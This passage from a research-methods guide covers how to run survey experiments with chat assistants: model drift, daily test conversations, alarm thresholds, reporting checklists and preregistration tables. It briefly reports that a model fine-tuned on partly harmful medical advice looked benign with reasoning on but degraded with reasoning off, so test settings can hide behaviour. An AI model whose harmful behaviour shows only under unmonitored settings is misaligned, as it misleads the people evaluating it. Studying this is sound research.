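| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | Often less familiar to respondents | The weights survive, but the host may change how it runs them |
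| An open-weight model stored and run by the researcher | Often less familiar to respondents | It lasts as long as the files and suitable hardware do |

Commercial models can behave differently through the programming interface than in the consumer app, which makes a survey chat less realistic. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the interface as in the ChatGPT app. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct for the gap between interface and app with a simple rule.

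A model with open weights can still change if another company hosts it. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models at hosting companies. A researcher who stores the model files can publish a checksum, a short code that changes if the files do. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) say in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that a self-hosted model can turn the supplementary material into a true replication package. They also describe an attempt to reproduce 18 published studies that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results.

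For a question about an assistant people already use, the hosted model is the better choice despite these drawbacks. The running study could add a smaller comparison with a stored model. With 250 people per arm, the standard error would be 1.8 points, too large to show that the two models have the same effect. But a later team could repeat that part with the same stored model after the hosted one is no longer available.

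### A daily test during fieldwork

Researchers can detect changes in the assistant by sending it the same test conversations every day. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early version, in which researchers asked ChatGPT fixed questions daily and monthly. For a chat study, the tests need to be whole conversations, sent through the survey's own software so that they cover the prompts and filters as well as the model.

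*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers three lessons for testing whether a model has changed. Researchers should first run the test twice on an unchanged model to see how much results vary by chance. They should measure the behaviour they care about, because an average over many behaviours can hide a change in one. The test must also use the same reasoning setting as the study. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, up to three quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

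In the hypothetical pilot, the correcting assistant failed most often with users who insisted, and the agreeable one with users who asked whether it was sure. Scripts based on these two kinds of user are best for the daily test, because a small change in the model will barely change the rate of a behaviour that almost always or almost never occurs. Each script is a fixed series of user messages that make sense whatever the assistant replies.

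Suppose the team runs 1,000 test conversations with the correcting assistant before launch and finds that it delivers the correction in 76%. It then runs 100 a day. The standard error of the difference between one day's rate and the baseline is

$$\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.045$$

The team could set the alarm at three standard errors, or about 13 points. If both assistants are tested daily for two weeks, the chance of any false alarm is roughly 7%. A real fall of 10 points would set off the alarm on only about one day in four. But if a quarter of respondents insist, a fall of that size lowers delivery in the arm by only 2.5 points. If the effect of correction is 4.4 points, the study's estimate then changes by about 0.1 points.

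Survey outcomes are much less useful for detecting a model change. Suppose the model changes after 600 respondents, and the difference between the arms is 5 points before the change and 2 points among the 400 respondents after it. The 3-point gap between those estimates has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the team could not tell whether the effect had changed.

The team should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, so that nobody can choose the response that gives the better result. For a study already under way, a reasonable rule is to run 300 more test conversations immediately and, if the shift persists, pause recruitment in both arms. If the assistants still deliver their treatments at or above the minimum rate set before launch, recruitment resumes, and the paper reports the effect before the change, after it and overall. If they don't, the team restarts the study before looking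 at any outcomes, and the paper also reports the abandoned part.

### What the reporting standards cover

GUIDE-LLM is the broadest checklist for this kind of work. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published it in 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, in Nature Human Behaviour. They developed it with a Delphi study, in which experts vote on proposals in rounds. In the first round, 68 experts rated candidate items on a five-point scale. In the second, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each revised item, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the panel included some of the paper's authors.

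The 14 items that passed cover:

- the purpose of using the model and the degree of automation
- the exact model and date, the means of access, the settings, any customisation and any memory across sessions
- the exact prompts and any system-wide instructions
- the handling of personal data
- human validation of the output and any later processing of it
- shared code
- funding and other competing interests

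Conversation transcripts, comparison with other models and the rationale for the prompts did not reach the threshold, so they are optional. That may suit a checklist that also covers studies using a model to classify text, but in a live-chat study the transcripts are the only record of what respondents read. A paper could complete all 14 items without showing one full conversation.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is closer to live chat because it concerns experiments on people. Its five principles are construct validity (measuring the right thing), internal validity (attributing the difference to the treatment), external validity (knowing where the result applies), statistical conclusion validity (having strong enough numerical evidence), and transparency, repeatability and verification. Its 33 guidelines turn these into practical steps, from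 preregistration to data sharing. The paper advises researchers to fix the model version and lists "model version drift" as a threat to internal validity. It also points out that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

### The argument over 0.005

The most contentious guideline sets the significance threshold for novel causal claims at $p < 0.005$ instead of the usual 0.05. It is meant to keep early false positives from misleading a young field in which researchers have many choices to make. If 20 of every 100 hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power, testing all 100 will detect 16 true effects on average. It will also produce 4 false positives at the 0.05 threshold, a fifth of all positive results, but only 0.4 at 0.005.

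The stricter threshold raises the sample needed to detect a 4-point difference with 80% power from 392 to 666 people per arm. Researchers who can't afford 70% more participants will miss more real effects, including harmful ones. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group, but the running study has only 500 per group.

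A low p-value can also result from using the wrong standard error. In the earlier example, average confidence varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a study has one prompt per arm and uses the ordinary standard error to make a claim about agreeable and correcting assistants in general. It will report a false effect about 42% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, and about 25% of the time at 0.005. Adding prompts would help that study more than a stricter threshold would.

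It makes sense to preregister a significance threshold of 0.005 for a surprising general claim and to justify a different threshold where errors would have different consequences. For instance, a company choosing between two equally cheap assistants loses little if it picks one on weaker evidence. In either case, the paper should report the exact p-value and the confidence interval, as the guidelines recommend.

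### What to preregister and publish

| Subject | Preregister | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The estimand, and the models, prompts and topics it covers | A conclusion with the same limits |
| Assistant | Model name, host, settings, prompts and retirement date | The code and the full input behind every reply |
| Piloting | How many prompts the team tried and how it chose | Any pilot results on the outcomes |
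| Delivery | The coding rule and the minimum rate | Delivery and dropout rates in each arm |
| Drift | The test conversations, the alarm and the response | Every test result, with its date |
| Analysis | Main outcome, sample size, threshold and treatment of failed chats | Estimates with intervals, and any departures from the plan |
| Conversations | How the team will remove identifying details | Transcripts linked to arms and survey answers |

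Much of this comes from existing standards. The row on piloting follows *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), which argues that trying another prompt is so easy that researchers can search for a result without leaving a trace. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an arbitrary number sways a model's estimates, and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Live-chat researchers can't test thousands of versions on people, but they can test them on simulated users. Readers need to know whether the team chose the prompt that delivered the treatment most reliably, which is good practice, or the one with the largest effect on the outcome, which would exaggerate the result.

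The list adds the most to existing checklists on delivery (whether the AI followed its prompt) and drift (whether the model changed during the study). Vignettes don't need these checks because their text is fixed. GUIDE-LLM includes human validation of a model's output, but not a delivery rate for each arm. The trial guidelines recommend tracking whether participants use the AI they were assigned, but this doesn't show whether the AI followed its prompt. They also recommend monitoring data quality during the study, but not testing the model.

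Requiring transcripts goes beyond GUIDE-LLM's 14 items, but Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting interaction logs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends archiving raw outputs. If respondents' messages are too personal to publish, the team can give other researchers controlled access to the transcripts.

The daily test conversations contain nothing from respondents, so the team can publish them in full. Before recruiting anyone, a later team can send the same scripts to its own assistant and compare the replies. If the two assistants behave differently, the later team can decide, before seeing any outcomes, whether it is repeating the original study or testing a new model.
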